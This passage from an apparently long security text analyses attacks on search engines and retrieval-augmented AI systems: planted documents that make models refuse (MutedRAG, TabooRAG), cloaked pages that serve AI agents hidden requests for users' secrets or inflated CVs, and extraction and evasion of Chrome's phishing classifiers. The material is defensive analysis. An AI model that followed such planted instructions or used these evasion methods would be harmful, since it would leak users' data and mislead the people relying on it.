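- They wrote an instruction telling the model to refuse, which is prompt injection.
- They asked another language model to write a text that would lead to a refusal.
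- They started with 50 meaningless tokens and replaced them by trial and error, keeping the changes that brought the system's response closer to a refusal.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) classifies all three as denial of service, so they have their own entry, separate from false answers.

The trial-and-error method blocked 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had answered before the attack, depending on the model, the dataset and the retriever. The researchers tested six small and medium-sized open models. The system retrieved five documents per question, so the model usually had four ordinary documents as well as the blocker.

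This method would be very slow against a web search engine. It took 160 rounds on average, with up to 32 new versions of the document in each, or about 5,000 versions. If the crawler visited the attacker's page once a day, testing these versions one at a time would take 14 years. An attacker could test them on a private system instead, but blockers made for one model rarely worked on another, blocking at most 19% of questions on the other small models and 13% on larger ones. The blockers also read like gibberish, which made them easy to detect, and rewording the question cut the success rate to between 2% and 16%.

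Shafran and colleagues also report that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam. This is plausible because a model that avoids unsafe answers more strictly can be made to refuse on more grounds. But the comparison covered only three models, and other safety benchmarks did not show the same pattern.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that exploits the model's safety training. It plants a forbidden request in a document, which makes the model refuse to answer anything. An attacker who knows how the retriever works can block several similar questions with one document. When the attacker lacked that knowledge, MutedRAG blocked 79% of HotpotQA questions on GPT-4, but only about 25% from each of the other two datasets.

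Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated both attacks on newer models. They also tested WDoS, an earlier attack that puts an instruction to refuse inside a safety warning, and added an attack of their own, TabooRAG. TabooRAG uses a language model to write a plausible document that contains no instruction but makes the subject of the question look dangerous, offensive or legally restricted. The attacker tests the document on a private stand-in system and never has to query the target.

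The table shows the share of questions each attack blocked on GPT-5.2. The second figure in each cell is the share after a filter screened new documents for prompt injection.

| Attack | Natural Questions | MS MARCO (web pages) | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming by trial and error | 21.5%, then 5.0% | 19.5%, then 4.6% | 25.2%, then 6.5% |
| MutedRAG | 5.6%, then 0.0% | 2.0%, then 2.0% | 4.6%, then 3.1% |
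| WDoS | 25.0%, then 0.0% | 8.5%, then 1.3% | 87.7%, then 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 76.3%, then 73.1% | 68.5%, then 67.8% | 94.5%, then 76.0% |

The older attacks mostly did badly on GPT-5.2, and the filter stopped most of what still worked. TabooRAG did much better and needed only about nine model calls per document, compared with about 3,900 for trial and error. Its documents also worked on models the attacker had not tested. Those written with the small model Llama-3-8B blocked 83.3% of the Natural Questions on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which gives different models similar reasons to refuse.

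They also say that invented details, such as the names of official files, are essential to the attack. When a filter screened new documents for plausibility, removing these details cut the attack's success rate from 75.0% to 11.1%. The filter admitted only 14.8% of the documents without details, but about three quarters of those admitted still blocked the answer, almost the same proportion as with details. The details therefore seem to have helped the documents pass the filter more than they helped persuade the model, though the comparison relies on few documents.

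Retrieving more documents doesn't reliably protect against these attacks. In the 2024 study, going from five documents to ten weakened the attack, probably because the model received more honest text. TabooRAG succeeded more often when the system retrieved more documents, perhaps because the planted one was more likely to be among them. Rewording the question lowered TabooRAG's success rate on MS MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8% but made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

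Like PoisonedRAG, all of these experiments placed the documents directly in the collection. They also gave the attacker the question in advance, whereas on the open web the attacker would have to guess what people will ask.

### What a demoted page has lost

Suppose hostile links push a boot shop's page from third place to 300th for "waterproof hiking boots". The index is intact, the search engine answers every query promptly, and someone who searches for the shop by name still finds the page.

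For people looking for boots, the page has lost availability. They are authorised to see it and it would help them, but hardly anyone reads 300 results. They can find it by name only if they have already heard of the shop.

Availability covers only the pages that a service *should* return, so a drop in rank is not always a loss of availability. Without this limit, every page that moved up would count as attacking the one it overtook. If a competitor publishes a better review and overtakes a shop's page, the shop loses visitors but availability has not failed. If hostile links push the page down, availability has failed, because the links don't make the page any less useful and it still belongs near the top by the operator's own standards.

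The operator's service is as available as before, but its ranking has lost integrity because an outsider has changed the order of results without authority. The shop still possesses its page and domain, and their integrity is intact, but it has lost visitors. Its case for getting them back depends on what searchers should have been able to find.

An operator can look for such losses by asking reviewers which pages belong in the top ten for a set of queries, then checking every day that those pages are still there. The operator has to check each page separately, because if one of 200 disappears, the overall share still present is 99.5%. In a retrieval-augmented system, the operator also has to check the answers, because a blocker document can stop the system from answering even when it has retrieved the boot shop's page.

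## Authenticity of pages, sources and signals

A counterfeit of the boot shop's site can reach the top ten without anybody altering a file, and a rival's bought links can pass for recommendations. In both cases the operator takes something for what it isn't. At least five kinds of thing in a search pipeline can be inauthentic:

| What may be fake | Example | Evidence that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
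| The author or site | A counterfeiter copies the boot shop's site to a lookalike address | The domain's name and age, links from known sites, a signature |
| The metadata | A five-year-old review carries today's date | Earlier crawled copies, the visible text |
| The version served to the crawler | The crawler gets hiking advice and people get a casino | A second fetch under another identity |
| The visitor | A scraper uses the name of Google's crawler | The visitor's network address, a signed request |
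| Clicks, links and reviews | One program clicks on a result 5,000 times | Timing, shared accounts, shared wording |

A classifier that reads one stored copy of a page can compare the brand on the page with the domain name, or the declared date with dates in the text, but it cannot check what the site served to other visitors. Metadata that a site declares about itself is especially easy to fake. For example, a site that copies boot reviews from another site can name its own address as the preferred one.

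### Genuine pages with false claims

Suppose the shop in Graz signs its pages with a cryptographic key, and one signed page claims that a leaky boot is waterproof. The signature is valid because the shop really did publish the claim. Meanwhile an anonymous blog reposts a laboratory's test, which found that the boot leaks. Nobody can tell who runs the blog, but every figure in the copy is correct. The shop's page is authentic and false, while the blog's is accurate and has no origin to check. (Parker's definition, which includes truth, would fail the shop's page.)

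Suppose a shop signs a page that contains a false claim, and a blog copies a laboratory's test figures for a boot. The signature ties the false claim to the shop. If reviewers check 20 of the shop's claims and find 12 false, the classifier can use that record when it scores the shop's next page. The blog has no such record, but the operator can compare its figures with the laboratory's original. A match shows that the blog copied the figures accurately, but it doesn't provide a second test of the boot.

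A classifier should not treat the signature itself as a sign of truth. If only large publishers sign their pages today, most signed pages in the training set will be reliable, and the classifier will learn to rate signed pages as reliable. A spammer can then register a domain and sign every page to get the same higher rating at almost no cost.

### Cloaking aimed at search crawlers

In its older form, cloaking shows the crawler a respectable page and people something else, such as a shop selling counterfeit handbags. *Semantic* cloaking changes the page's meaning, not just its structure, according to *Detecting Cloaking in Web Pages* (2006), a report on a talk by Baoning Wu of Lehigh University. Sites also vary their pages for honest reasons, such as to fit a small screen.

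*Cloaker Catcher* (2017) sorts cloaking techniques by how a site recognises its visitors. The site may check the user agent (the name the visitor's software declares), the link the visitor followed, whether the visitor runs JavaScript or has been there before, or the visitor's network address. Checking addresses takes more work, since the site needs a list of the addresses that crawlers use. It is also more effective, because a crawler's operator can change the user agent in a second but has to pay for new addresses.

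People sell lists of crawler addresses for use in cloaking. For their 2016 study *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained ten cloaking programs priced from $167 to $13,188. Three relied on the same list of 54,166 crawler addresses, which its owner updated twice a day and sold for $350 a year. Another list covered more than 50 million addresses, including those of security companies and whole universities.

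Cloaking was common for some searches and rare for others. Invernizzi and colleagues estimated that 11.7% of the top 100 Google results for luxury brands cloaked, along with 4.9% of ads for terms such as weight-loss products. Earlier studies they cite found cloaking in 2.2% of searches for trending terms, but in 61% of the results for one query about buying a named drug. These figures are a decade old and mostly come from queries the researchers chose because spammers target them, so they are weak evidence of how common cloaking is on the web as a whole.

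### Pages shown only to AI agents

Cloaking sites can also single out AI agents that browse the web. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes an attacker who controls a web server, knows what distinguishes agents from people, and wants the agent to do something its user hasn't authorised. The server sends the harmful version of a page to agents and a harmless version to people and Google's crawler. A search engine can therefore index and recommend the page without seeing the harmful version.

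Zychlinski tested this on one internal site, using a programming assistant with three language models. The version of the site for agents contained a request for a secret stored on the user's machine, and the attack succeeded with all three models. This shows that the attack is possible, but one site and three models are too few to estimate how often it would work elsewhere.

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the AI security company SPLX, describes a test in which an agent scored five invented job applicants from their online CVs. One applicant's site served agents a version with grander titles and achievements, and she came first with 88 out of 100. When the researchers gave the model the CVs that people see, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores stayed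 the same.

The model may have rated both CVs sensibly, since a person would probably also have preferred the inflated one. The attack exploited the assumption that the agent and the employer were reading the same document. The employer could open the link, find an ordinary CV and have no idea why the agent rated it highly. SPLX sells protection against such attacks and ran the test on its own pages, so the result isn't evidence that anyone is doing this to real employers.

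A site can target an agent only if it recognises the software that fetches pages for it, which may belong to another company. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found a way to trace the connection:

1. They set up 20 sites about invented people and companies. Each site had ten details, such as a home town, that a program filled in differently for each visitor.
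2. They recorded which visitor got which details, counting each combination of declared name and network as one visitor.
3. After two months they asked 22 chatbots about the sites, and 18 gave usable answers.
4. If a chatbot repeated at least two details that only one visitor had received, they concluded that this visitor had supplied the chatbot.

The chance of guessing two such details correctly is about one in a million for any one visitor. Each site had 592 visitors on average, so an accidental match with any one of them is more likely, though still rare.

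Six of the 18 chatbots repeated details that the sites had served to what looked like an ordinary browser. The researchers also count ten that repeated details served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Their results table lists eleven, but two of these are Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, whose owners run the Google and Bing crawlers. The visits under Google's name came from Google's own network, so they were probably genuine.

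A site that serves a false page only to Google's crawler could thus mislead a chatbot whose own software has never visited the site. The chatbot may also keep repeating the false version after the site is gone. Seiden and colleagues later took half the sites offline and used robots.txt to bar all crawlers from the other half, and 12 of the 18 chatbots kept repeating content from both groups.

### Fetching a page twice

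To detect cloaking, the operator has to fetch the page under at least two identities, such as a declared crawler and an ordinary browser, and compare the results. Wang, Savage and Voelker used this approach to track cloaking in search results for more than five months. The comparison is difficult because many legitimate pages also change between visits.

One simple measure compares the images in the two copies. If E₁ and E₂ are the two sets of images, the difference is:

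1 − |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

The fraction is the number of images that appear in both copies divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose each copy of a handbag shop's page has 10 images and they share four. That makes 16 different images, so the difference is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. A news site might also score 0.75, so the operator fetches each page several times under the *same* identity to measure how much it normally changes. If the shop's page changes by 0.05 and the news page by 0.60, the difference between identities is 15 times the normal change for the shop but only 1.25 times for the news site, so the shop deserves a closer look.

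Invernizzi and colleagues fed measures like this one, together with comparisons of text, layout, topics and redirects, into a classifier. They fetched each page three times under each of 11 identities, which differed in browser, network and behaviour. The classifier correctly labelled 95.5% of 94,946 test addresses, wrongly flagging 0.9% of the uncloaked pages and missing 18% of the cloaked ones.

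About a fifth of those addresses were cloaked, a far higher share than a general index would contain. If 2% of the invented index's million daily pages were cloaked, the classifier would flag 16,400 of them along with 8,820 honest pages, so about 65% of its flags would be right. The true figure might be slightly higher, because some of the supposedly honest sites in the test carried cloaked ads. Checking all the pages would take 33 million fetches a day. A reduced system with a desktop browser, a mobile browser and Google's crawler still raised few false alarms but missed roughly twice as many cloaked pages. An operator would probably use even this reduced system only on pages that rank for queries that spammers have reason to target.

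The comparison fails when both fetches get the same version. This can happen in several ways:

- The site knows the operator's addresses and recognises the "ordinary browser" as another crawler.
- The hidden version appears only after a click, on a mobile network or in one country.
- The site shows it only on the first visit from each address, so a check that reuses addresses arrives too late.
- The site reserves it for one company's AI agent, and neither fetch came from that agent.

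The last case is hard for a search engine to check because it can copy an agent's declared name but can't send requests from the agent company's network. The agent's operator could compare the page its agent receives with a copy fetched through an ordinary home connection, at least before the agent does anything it can't undo.

Invernizzi and colleagues suggest that search engines attach a short summary of the crawled page to each result, so that the visitor's browser can warn them if the page they receive is very different. A site couldn't avoid this check without also hiding its scam from its victims. But pages that change often would set off false warnings, and any scheme in which browsers report what people see raises privacy concerns.

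### Impersonated sites in search results

Cloaking hides what a site contains, while impersonation misrepresents who runs it, and attackers often combine the two. *Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026) describes three ways for harmful pages to reach the top of a results page: attackers can manipulate the ranking, buy an ad, or break into a genuine site that already ranks. The third is mainly a loss of possession, because the domain is genuine but an attacker controls it.

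Microsoft reported in May 2026 that, since March, it had identified more than 150 sites in one group of attacks that offered downloads of well-known hardware utilities. Each download contained the real tool and a malicious file. The tool worked, so people who installed it had little reason for suspicion. A classifier that compared the tool with the original would find a match, so it would also have to check everything else in the package.

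An attacker who buys an ad does not need to rank in the ordinary results. In May 2025 the security firm ReliaQuest described employees who searched for their company's payroll site on their phones and followed a sponsored link to a fake Microsoft login page. The attackers then used the stolen passwords to redirect salaries. An operator who checks only the ordinary results would miss this attack, even though the employees saw the ad and the results on the same page.

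China's computer emergency centre and the security firm ThreatBook attributed about 277,800 machines infected over two weeks in December 2025 to one group. According to Rijo, the group had pushed fake installers for Chrome and Notepad++ to the top of Bing's results.

A classifier can learn some signs of impersonation, such as a bank's logo on a domain registered last week. Honest resellers, fan sites and news reports also show other people's logos, so this sign is more reliable when the page also asks the user to enter a password or download a file. For the most copied brands, the operator can keep a list of official domains, but it wouldn't include small businesses such as the shop in Graz.

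### Reviews and endorsements

Clicks, links and reviews can all come from someone with an interest in the outcome. This is hard to detect from a single click or review, but easier to detect from a pattern, such as a thousand clicks arriving at regular intervals from new accounts.

Sometimes the review itself contains enough evidence. In the study of YouTube reviews mentioned earlier, many videos were product lists set to stock footage, some with a synthetic voice. Bevendorff and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 4,555 transcripts labelled by automatic clustering and tested it on 200 labelled by hand. It accurately separated the scripted videos from those in which a person showed the product on camera. But it relies only on patterns of language, so it can't detect whether a review is correct. If a spammer hires an actor to talk casually about boots he has never worn, the classifier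 may well label the video authentic.

A good sign of spam can lose its value once spammers know about it. *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval* (Potthast, 2025) summarises a study of about 7,400 product queries. Review pages with more than 40 affiliate links were mostly spam, and the number of affiliate links on pages in Google's results stayed at about 35 to 40. Potthast wonders whether Google tolerates links up to some unstated limit and successful sites have settled just below it. The data fit that explanation but can't confirm it, and Google objected that the queries were a tiny sample of its traffic.

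Potthast's group also tested paid endorsements inside generated answers. Only about a third of participants recognised the advertising. Classifiers detected it quite well, partly because the language models introduced products in repetitive ways, so a more careful advertiser would presumably be harder to catch.

### Manufactured agreement and the Pravda network

Readers and language models tend to treat a claim as true when many sources repeat it. This is reasonable if the sources are independent. Suppose each site is 70% likely to repeat a claim if it's true and 30% likely if it's false. One site repeating the claim multiplies the odds that it's true by 7/3. Starting from even odds, five independent sites raise the probability to 98.6%. If four of the five copied the first, the probability should stay at 70%. A system that treats the copies as separate evidence makes the same "naive" independence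 assumption as the spam filter worked by hand.

OpenWebSearch.EU's *Fighting Misinformation with the Open Web Index* warns that false content can gain credibility as models retrieve, summarise and rank each other's output. The article describes VERITAS, a prototype fact-checking assistant for claims about the war in Ukraine. It searches the last 30 days of crawled pages and cites its sources. Readers can open the cited pages, but they can't tell from the citations alone whether five pages share one author. The 30-day limit could also favour whoever publishes the most.

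The best-known dispute about manufactured agreement concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about 33% of responses. Its analysts had tested each chatbot on 15 of those claims with three prompts per claim, for a total of 450 responses. One prompt was a neutral question, one assumed the claim was true, and one was written as if by somebody who wanted to spread it. NewsGuard concluded that the network was influencing chatbots by flooding the web with articles.

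In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put their own questions to four chatbots. They found that about 5% of the answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to a Pravda site. They argue that these references mostly reflect data voids, subjects that few reliable sites cover, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation. They describe their study as small.

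The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard started from claims known to come from the network, and two of its three kinds of prompt steered the chatbot towards the false answer. Its 33% is a fair warning about what a chatbot will repeat when prompted this way, but a poor estimate of what an ordinary user will encounter. The 5% depends just as much on the choice of questions. Neither test examined the training data, so neither can show whether a model learned a claim in training or found it by searching the web.

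The explanations are also compatible. A network that publishes on everything will fill some data voids whether or not it means to, much as the seller of the boot spray owns the only pages that name it. Gaps in coverage probably explain much of where the false claims get through, but the network still does harm, because without its articles the chatbot would have had no false claims to repeat.

An operator can test this by comparing answers on well-covered and thinly covered subjects, with web search on and off. If the problem is mostly data voids, the system should decline to answer when only one publisher covers a claim. If the number of articles affects answers even on well-covered subjects, the operator should group copied articles and count each group once. Grouping by exact wording won't catch articles that a language model has rewritten, so the operator also has to check for shared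 owners, servers and publication times.

### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signatures can verify some facts about a file's origin. The signer hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard that uses such signatures for media. A signed record attached to a photograph lists, for example, the camera that took it and any later edits. If the record is valid, the operator knows who vouches for that history. The record doesn't prove that the history is true or that the scene was real, because someone can use a signing camera to photograph a screen. A missing record proves nothing either, since a screenshot doesn't include the record and many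 websites remove it when they resize an image.

Some camera makers and several companies with image generators, including OpenAI and Google, attach these signed records. Most images on the web still have none, so demoting unsigned images in search results would mainly hurt honest sites. Signed records are also much more common for images and video than for text, and most classifiers in a search pipeline take text as input.

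Crawlers can also sign their requests using a scheme called Web Bot Auth, in which the operator publishes a public key and the crawler signs each request with the matching private key. A site can then reject a scraper that falsely uses a well-known crawler's name. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. The scheme is voluntary, however, and *FP-Agent* (2026) calls voluntary systems ineffective because not all browsing agents identify themselves.

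That judgement is too harsh if the site only wants to recognise visitors it trusts, because a valid signature still excludes impostors. It's fair if the site wants to keep agents out, because an unsigned visitor could be a person or an agent that looks like an ordinary browser, as the agents behind six of the chatbots in the canary-token study did. A signature also identifies only whoever fetches the page. When a search company passes a page on to a chatbot, the site owner has no signature from the chatbot's operator and may never learn that the chatbot was involved.

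Another drawback of signed requests is that they also identify the crawler to dishonest sites. A cloaking site could check the signature instead of paying for a list of crawler addresses. Zychlinski, by contrast, recommends that agents vary their browser characteristics to blend in with people. A search engine could reasonably sign its normal visits and make a small number of unannounced ones to check for cloaking, though some honest sites will block the unannounced visits.

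### Generated text

A page written by a language model can still be authentic. The shop in Graz, for example, might use one to translate its reviews. The page becomes inauthentic if it presents generated text as the experience of a hiker who wore the boots. To find such pages, an operator first needs to identify generated text, and Potthast argues that this is harder than published results suggest.

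Many detectors of machine-generated text have very high reported accuracy on benchmarks but do much worse on new material. Potthast traces this to how researchers set up the problem. They train a classifier to separate texts by certain models from texts by certain people, which works if every future text comes from one of those sources. On the web, anyone could be the author, and no sample can represent all human writers. A model's texts also vary a lot with its instructions. The realistic question is whether a particular model wrote a given text, which authorship researchers call verification.

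Benchmarks can also be too easy. If the generated texts contain odd formatting that the human ones lack, a classifier may learn the formatting instead of the style. Potthast's group found such flaws in the data and thinks they may explain part of the high accuracy. An operator who chooses a detector by its benchmark score could easily end up with one that a spammer can defeat by cleaning up the formatting.

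Writers can also disguise their style. In an earlier experiment, Potthast's group used a program that replaced carefully chosen words with synonyms. Changing about 3% of a text, or some 22 words in 750, was enough to make an automatic method attribute two texts by the same author to different people. The experiment predates today's language models and didn't test whether human experts would be fooled, but it suggests that style is weak evidence when the writer has a reason to hide it.

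Newer models leave fewer traces of machine generation in their text. Researchers measured the variety of three-character sequences in texts of different lengths. Many earlier models produced less variety than people, especially in long texts, but OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both now old themselves, closely matched the human pattern. This result doesn't prove that detection is impossible, but it removes a clue that detectors might have used.

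Potthast also reports that language models favour generated text over authentic text during retrieval. If a retrieval system has the same bias, a spammer can generate a hundred reviews with little effort, and they may outrank one by an honest reviewer who spent a week walking in the boots. The operator can test for this bias without a detector by having a model rewrite a sample of known human pages, keeping the facts the same, and checking whether the rewritten versions rank higher.

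## Possession of models, indexes and domains

An operator can lose control of something that stays genuine, correct and online. If a spammer builds a copy of the invented index's spam filter, the original keeps running and its tags don't change, but the spammer can now test pages on the copy in private. Attackers often use a loss of possession to prepare another attack. A copied model helps with evasion, a captured document store with index poisoning, and a captured domain with impersonation.

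Security guides often leave out possession. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists eleven major attacks, including model extraction, but maps their effects only to confidentiality, integrity and availability. It is therefore worth checking, for each kind of asset, whether possession covers a loss that the other properties do not.

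### Copying a model from its answers

In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to a model, records the answers and fits a second model to reproduce them. Simple classifiers need almost no fitting. The spam filter in the hand-worked example adds a fixed weight for each listed word. If it shows its scores, a page with none of those words scores −3.89, the log prior odds. A page with one spam word scores −0.90, and the difference of about 3.0 is that word's weight. An attacker could recover all the weights of a 10,000-word filter with 10,001 queries. If the filter shows only "spam" or "honest", the attacker has to work out the weights from which combinations of words flip the label, which takes many more queries.

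A copy of a complex model is only approximate, but it can still be useful if it is accurate on the content the attacker cares about. For example, someone who writes fake boot reviews can use a copy that misjudges recipes.

Rankers are exposed differently because a page of results already contains the labels. If an engine puts one page third and another seventh, the copy should score the third-placed page higher. Ten results give 45 such pairs, so 300 queries give 13,500. In the US antitrust case against Google, an exhibit published by the Justice Department records the view that hundreds of query and result combinations would be enough to approximate certain Google signals and begin to recreate its search. Google trained RankEmbed, one of its ranking models, on a sample from a single month of search data, according to the same exhibit. Approximating a few signals falls far short of copying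 a ranker that combines many, but a spammer may need only the few that respond to wording. According to another Justice Department exhibit, competitors who had clicks, addresses and queries could easily work out the main components of the final score, though outsiders don't normally have the clicks.

An embedding model reveals more per query than a classifier does, because it returns hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of one label. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2024 that they could spend about $200 to train their own models on the purchased outputs of commercial embedding models and roughly match their retrieval quality. A spammer with such a copy can measure how closely any wording matches a query without publishing it.

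When a spammer copies a classifier, confidentiality covers most of the loss, because the spammer learns something about the model that the operator kept secret. The operator also loses possession, since the copy keeps working even after the operator closes the spammer's account. Possession can also be lost without any loss of confidentiality. If a model's files are public under a licence that forbids commercial use, someone who sells access to the model discloses nothing, but the rights holder has still lost control of it, as in Parker's example of software piracy.

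### Chrome's phishing filter

Some operators distribute the model themselves. Chrome runs a phishing classifier on the user's computer, so anybody can take it apart. Liang, Su and colleagues did this in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016) and found a logistic regression with 2,130 scoring rules built from 1,009 features, such as whether the page has a password field or contains a certain phrase. They could read the weights in the browser's memory, but Google had hashed the features to hide what they were.

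Hashing doesn't hide a value that someone can guess, because they can hash the guess and compare. The hashed features were mostly ordinary words, domains and parts of URLs, so Liang and colleagues hashed long lists of candidates and looked for matches. They recovered 815 features, enough to read 1,807 rules (84.8%) completely and another 196 in part.

They then altered 100 recent phishing pages in two ways, adding features that the filter associated with honest pages or removing features that it associated with phishing. Each approach got all 100 pages past the latest version of Chrome. Adding six terms to one copy of a bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. In log-odds, that is a fall from 6.57 to −0.95, or about 1.25 per term, not much more than the 1.10 that an honest word takes off in the filter worked by hand. The researchers needed to know which terms the filter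 counted, but those terms didn't need to have an especially large effect.

Liang and colleagues proposed deep learning as a remedy, arguing that nobody can trace a deep network's internal features back to particular words on a page. Chrome later added a neural network that classifies a page from its screenshot. In 2023, a team that included some of the same researchers extracted this classifier and evaded it too (Miao, Feng and colleagues, *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*).

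| | Liang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Logistic regression on addresses, page structure and words | Neural network on a screenshot shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels |
| What they recovered | 84.8% of the rules in full | The whole model, 3.05 MB |
| Phishing pages that evaded it | 100 of 100 | 135 of 135 |
| Typical effort per page | Two to four added features | 10.7 minutes on a laptop processor |

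Anybody who holds the network can attack it without understanding its features, by calculating how each pixel affects the score and altering the ones that matter. When 23 computer science students looked for the changes, they did little better than guessing, finding altered areas on 34% of the altered pages and reporting them on 33% of the unaltered ones. Chrome still included the older classifier, and the 2016 method still beat it.

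Two simple defences worked well against the altered pages. After retraining on 50 of them, the network detected all of the other 85, and smoothing the screenshots let the original network detect 92 of the 135. But the researchers had designed all of these pages to evade the original network. An attacker could extract the retrained network from the next update and design new pages to evade it.

Google keeps part of the decision on its own servers. By the time of the second study, when a page scored above the threshold on the older classifier, Chrome reported it to Google and blocked it only if Google confirmed the result. This protects legitimate pages from false positives, but a phishing page that scores below the threshold doesn't trigger the check.

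Possession adds little here. Google chose to distribute the model, and what it lost was the secrecy of the hashed features.

### Copied search results

SerpApi, a US company, automatically copies search results and sells access to them for use by other programs. Google sued it in December 2025. DeLaine Prado (2025), in *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, accuses the company of bypassing measures that protect other people's copyrighted content in the results. According to IPWatchdog's *Google Sues SerpApi for ‘Parasitic’ Scraping and Circumvention of Protection Measures* (2025), the complaint puts SerpApi's automated requests at hundreds of millions a day, up by as much as 25,000% in two years. SerpApi replies that it provides only results anyone can see in an ordinary browser and doesn't enter private accounts.

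Google sued SerpApi under a US copyright law against bypassing technical barriers. The barrier was SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025 to check that queries come from real users. The judge dismissed the claims in July 2026. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026), she agreed that disguising automated requests to get past SearchGuard counts as circumvention. But the law protects only barriers around copyrighted works, and she treated addresses, snippets and other plain results as facts rather than copyrighted works. Google can't bring that part of the claim again. It could still try to show that the owners of licensed images in its results had authorised the barrier, according to Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*.

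Google then narrowed its case in August by dropping its theories about Shopping and Maps (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*). In November the judge found the amended complaint deficient too, because it didn't allege enough to show that the content was creative enough for protection (Weld, 2026, *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit*). Google had until 30 November to amend it again. The judge did not rule that scraping is lawful (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). Reddit has a separate suit against SerpApi that raises similar questions.

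Bulk copying of search results is the loss in this section that depends most on the concept of possession. Google's results were public, so copying them didn't breach confidentiality. It also didn't alter the results or stop Google from answering queries. But Google lost control over who could take its results in bulk and resell them. Possession belongs to the rightful holder, however, and the court found no right over plain results under this particular law. Contracts might provide one, and the EU has a separate right that protects some databases. An operator can record the loss in its threat model whether or not it has such a right, but it can't assume that a court will stop the copying.

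A competitor that has collected a million result pages still doesn't have the index, because it sees only the documents that ranked for the queries it sent. But those result pages are excellent data for training a copy of the ranker.

### Stored embeddings that attackers can read

A retrieval system often stores its documents' embeddings in a separate database. Someone who steals the embeddings can sometimes recover the text, but an operator might protect them less carefully than the documents because they look like meaningless lists of numbers. To recover a text, a program guesses it, computes the guess's embedding, compares that with the stolen one, and repeatedly corrects the guess. In 2023, researchers at Cornell University used this method to recover 92% of 32-token texts exactly. They had access to the model that had produced the embeddings, and longer texts are harder to recover.

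Text recovered from the embeddings in a public web index is mostly text that anyone can already read. The exception is text from pages that their owners have since taken down, since the embeddings of those pages may survive in every copy of the index. The risk is much greater for a company that uses the same technology for contracts or medical notes.

This example supports the concept of possession better than the encrypted backup did. An operator whose embeddings were stolen in 2020 might have concluded that nobody could read the stolen file. By 2023 that conclusion was unsafe, and the operator couldn't get the file back. If the operator had recorded the theft as a loss of possession, even though nothing had been disclosed, it would have known which old incidents to reconsider when the new method appeared.

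### One user overwriting another's documents

Open WebUI is software that organisations run on their own machines to chat with language models and search their own documents. Before version 0.9.0, one of its functions let users replace a document collection without checking that they owned it. According to the official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-44554* (2026), the software by default deleted the existing collection before writing the new content. The victim's language model would then answer from the attacker's documents.

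According to Corgea's *Open WebUI has Knowledge Base Destruction and RAG Poisoning*, the attacker needed an ordinary account and the collection's identifier, which a second flaw made easy to find. The false content would remain until somebody rebuilt the collection from the source files. The record rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10, with a high effect on integrity and availability and no effect on confidentiality. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

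The same software had other, similar flaws. GCVE's *GHSA-JJP7-G2JW-WH3J* (2026) describes how a user with permission to read shared files could overwrite them. Orr (2026), in *PYSEC-2026-2699*, found that the software checked access to some kinds of collection but not to knowledge bases. A later GitLab advisory describes an upload function that skipped the normal function's write-permission check. An operator who tests only the main route to a document store could easily miss such flaws.

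In one sense, the attacker takes possession of the victim's collection. The category of possession is more useful for finding the cause of the attack than for describing the losses, because integrity already covers the false documents, availability covers the missing ones, and both losses have the same repair. The software did not check who controlled the collection, so the fix was an ownership check. A filter for suspicious text would have left the vulnerability in place.

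### What the Yandex and Google leaks gave away

In January 2023, somebody posted about 45 gigabytes of source code from Yandex, Russia's largest search company, on a hacking forum. Yandex denied being hacked and said the code differed from the version it was using. Search marketers found more than 1,900 ranking factors in the code. In May 2024, marketers published internal Google documentation that had accidentally appeared online. It described about 14,000 attributes that Google could store about pages, links and sites, but not how much weight each carried in ranking. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine and warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information.

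People publicly used the two leaks mostly for commentary. Marketers compiled lists of factors and compared them with the companies' earlier statements. No well-documented spam campaign depended on either leak, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, since a spammer who found a useful weakness would have good reason to keep it secret.

A leaked list of features, even without weights, can reduce the number of queries needed to extract a model. Suppose an attacker suspects that a filter uses some of 100,000 words. If the filter shows its scores, testing every word takes 100,001 queries. If a leak reveals that the filter uses only 2,000 of those words, the attacker needs 2,001. Such a leak is mainly a loss of confidentiality, though the owner also loses possession in the sense that nobody can recall the copies.

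### Domains that change hands

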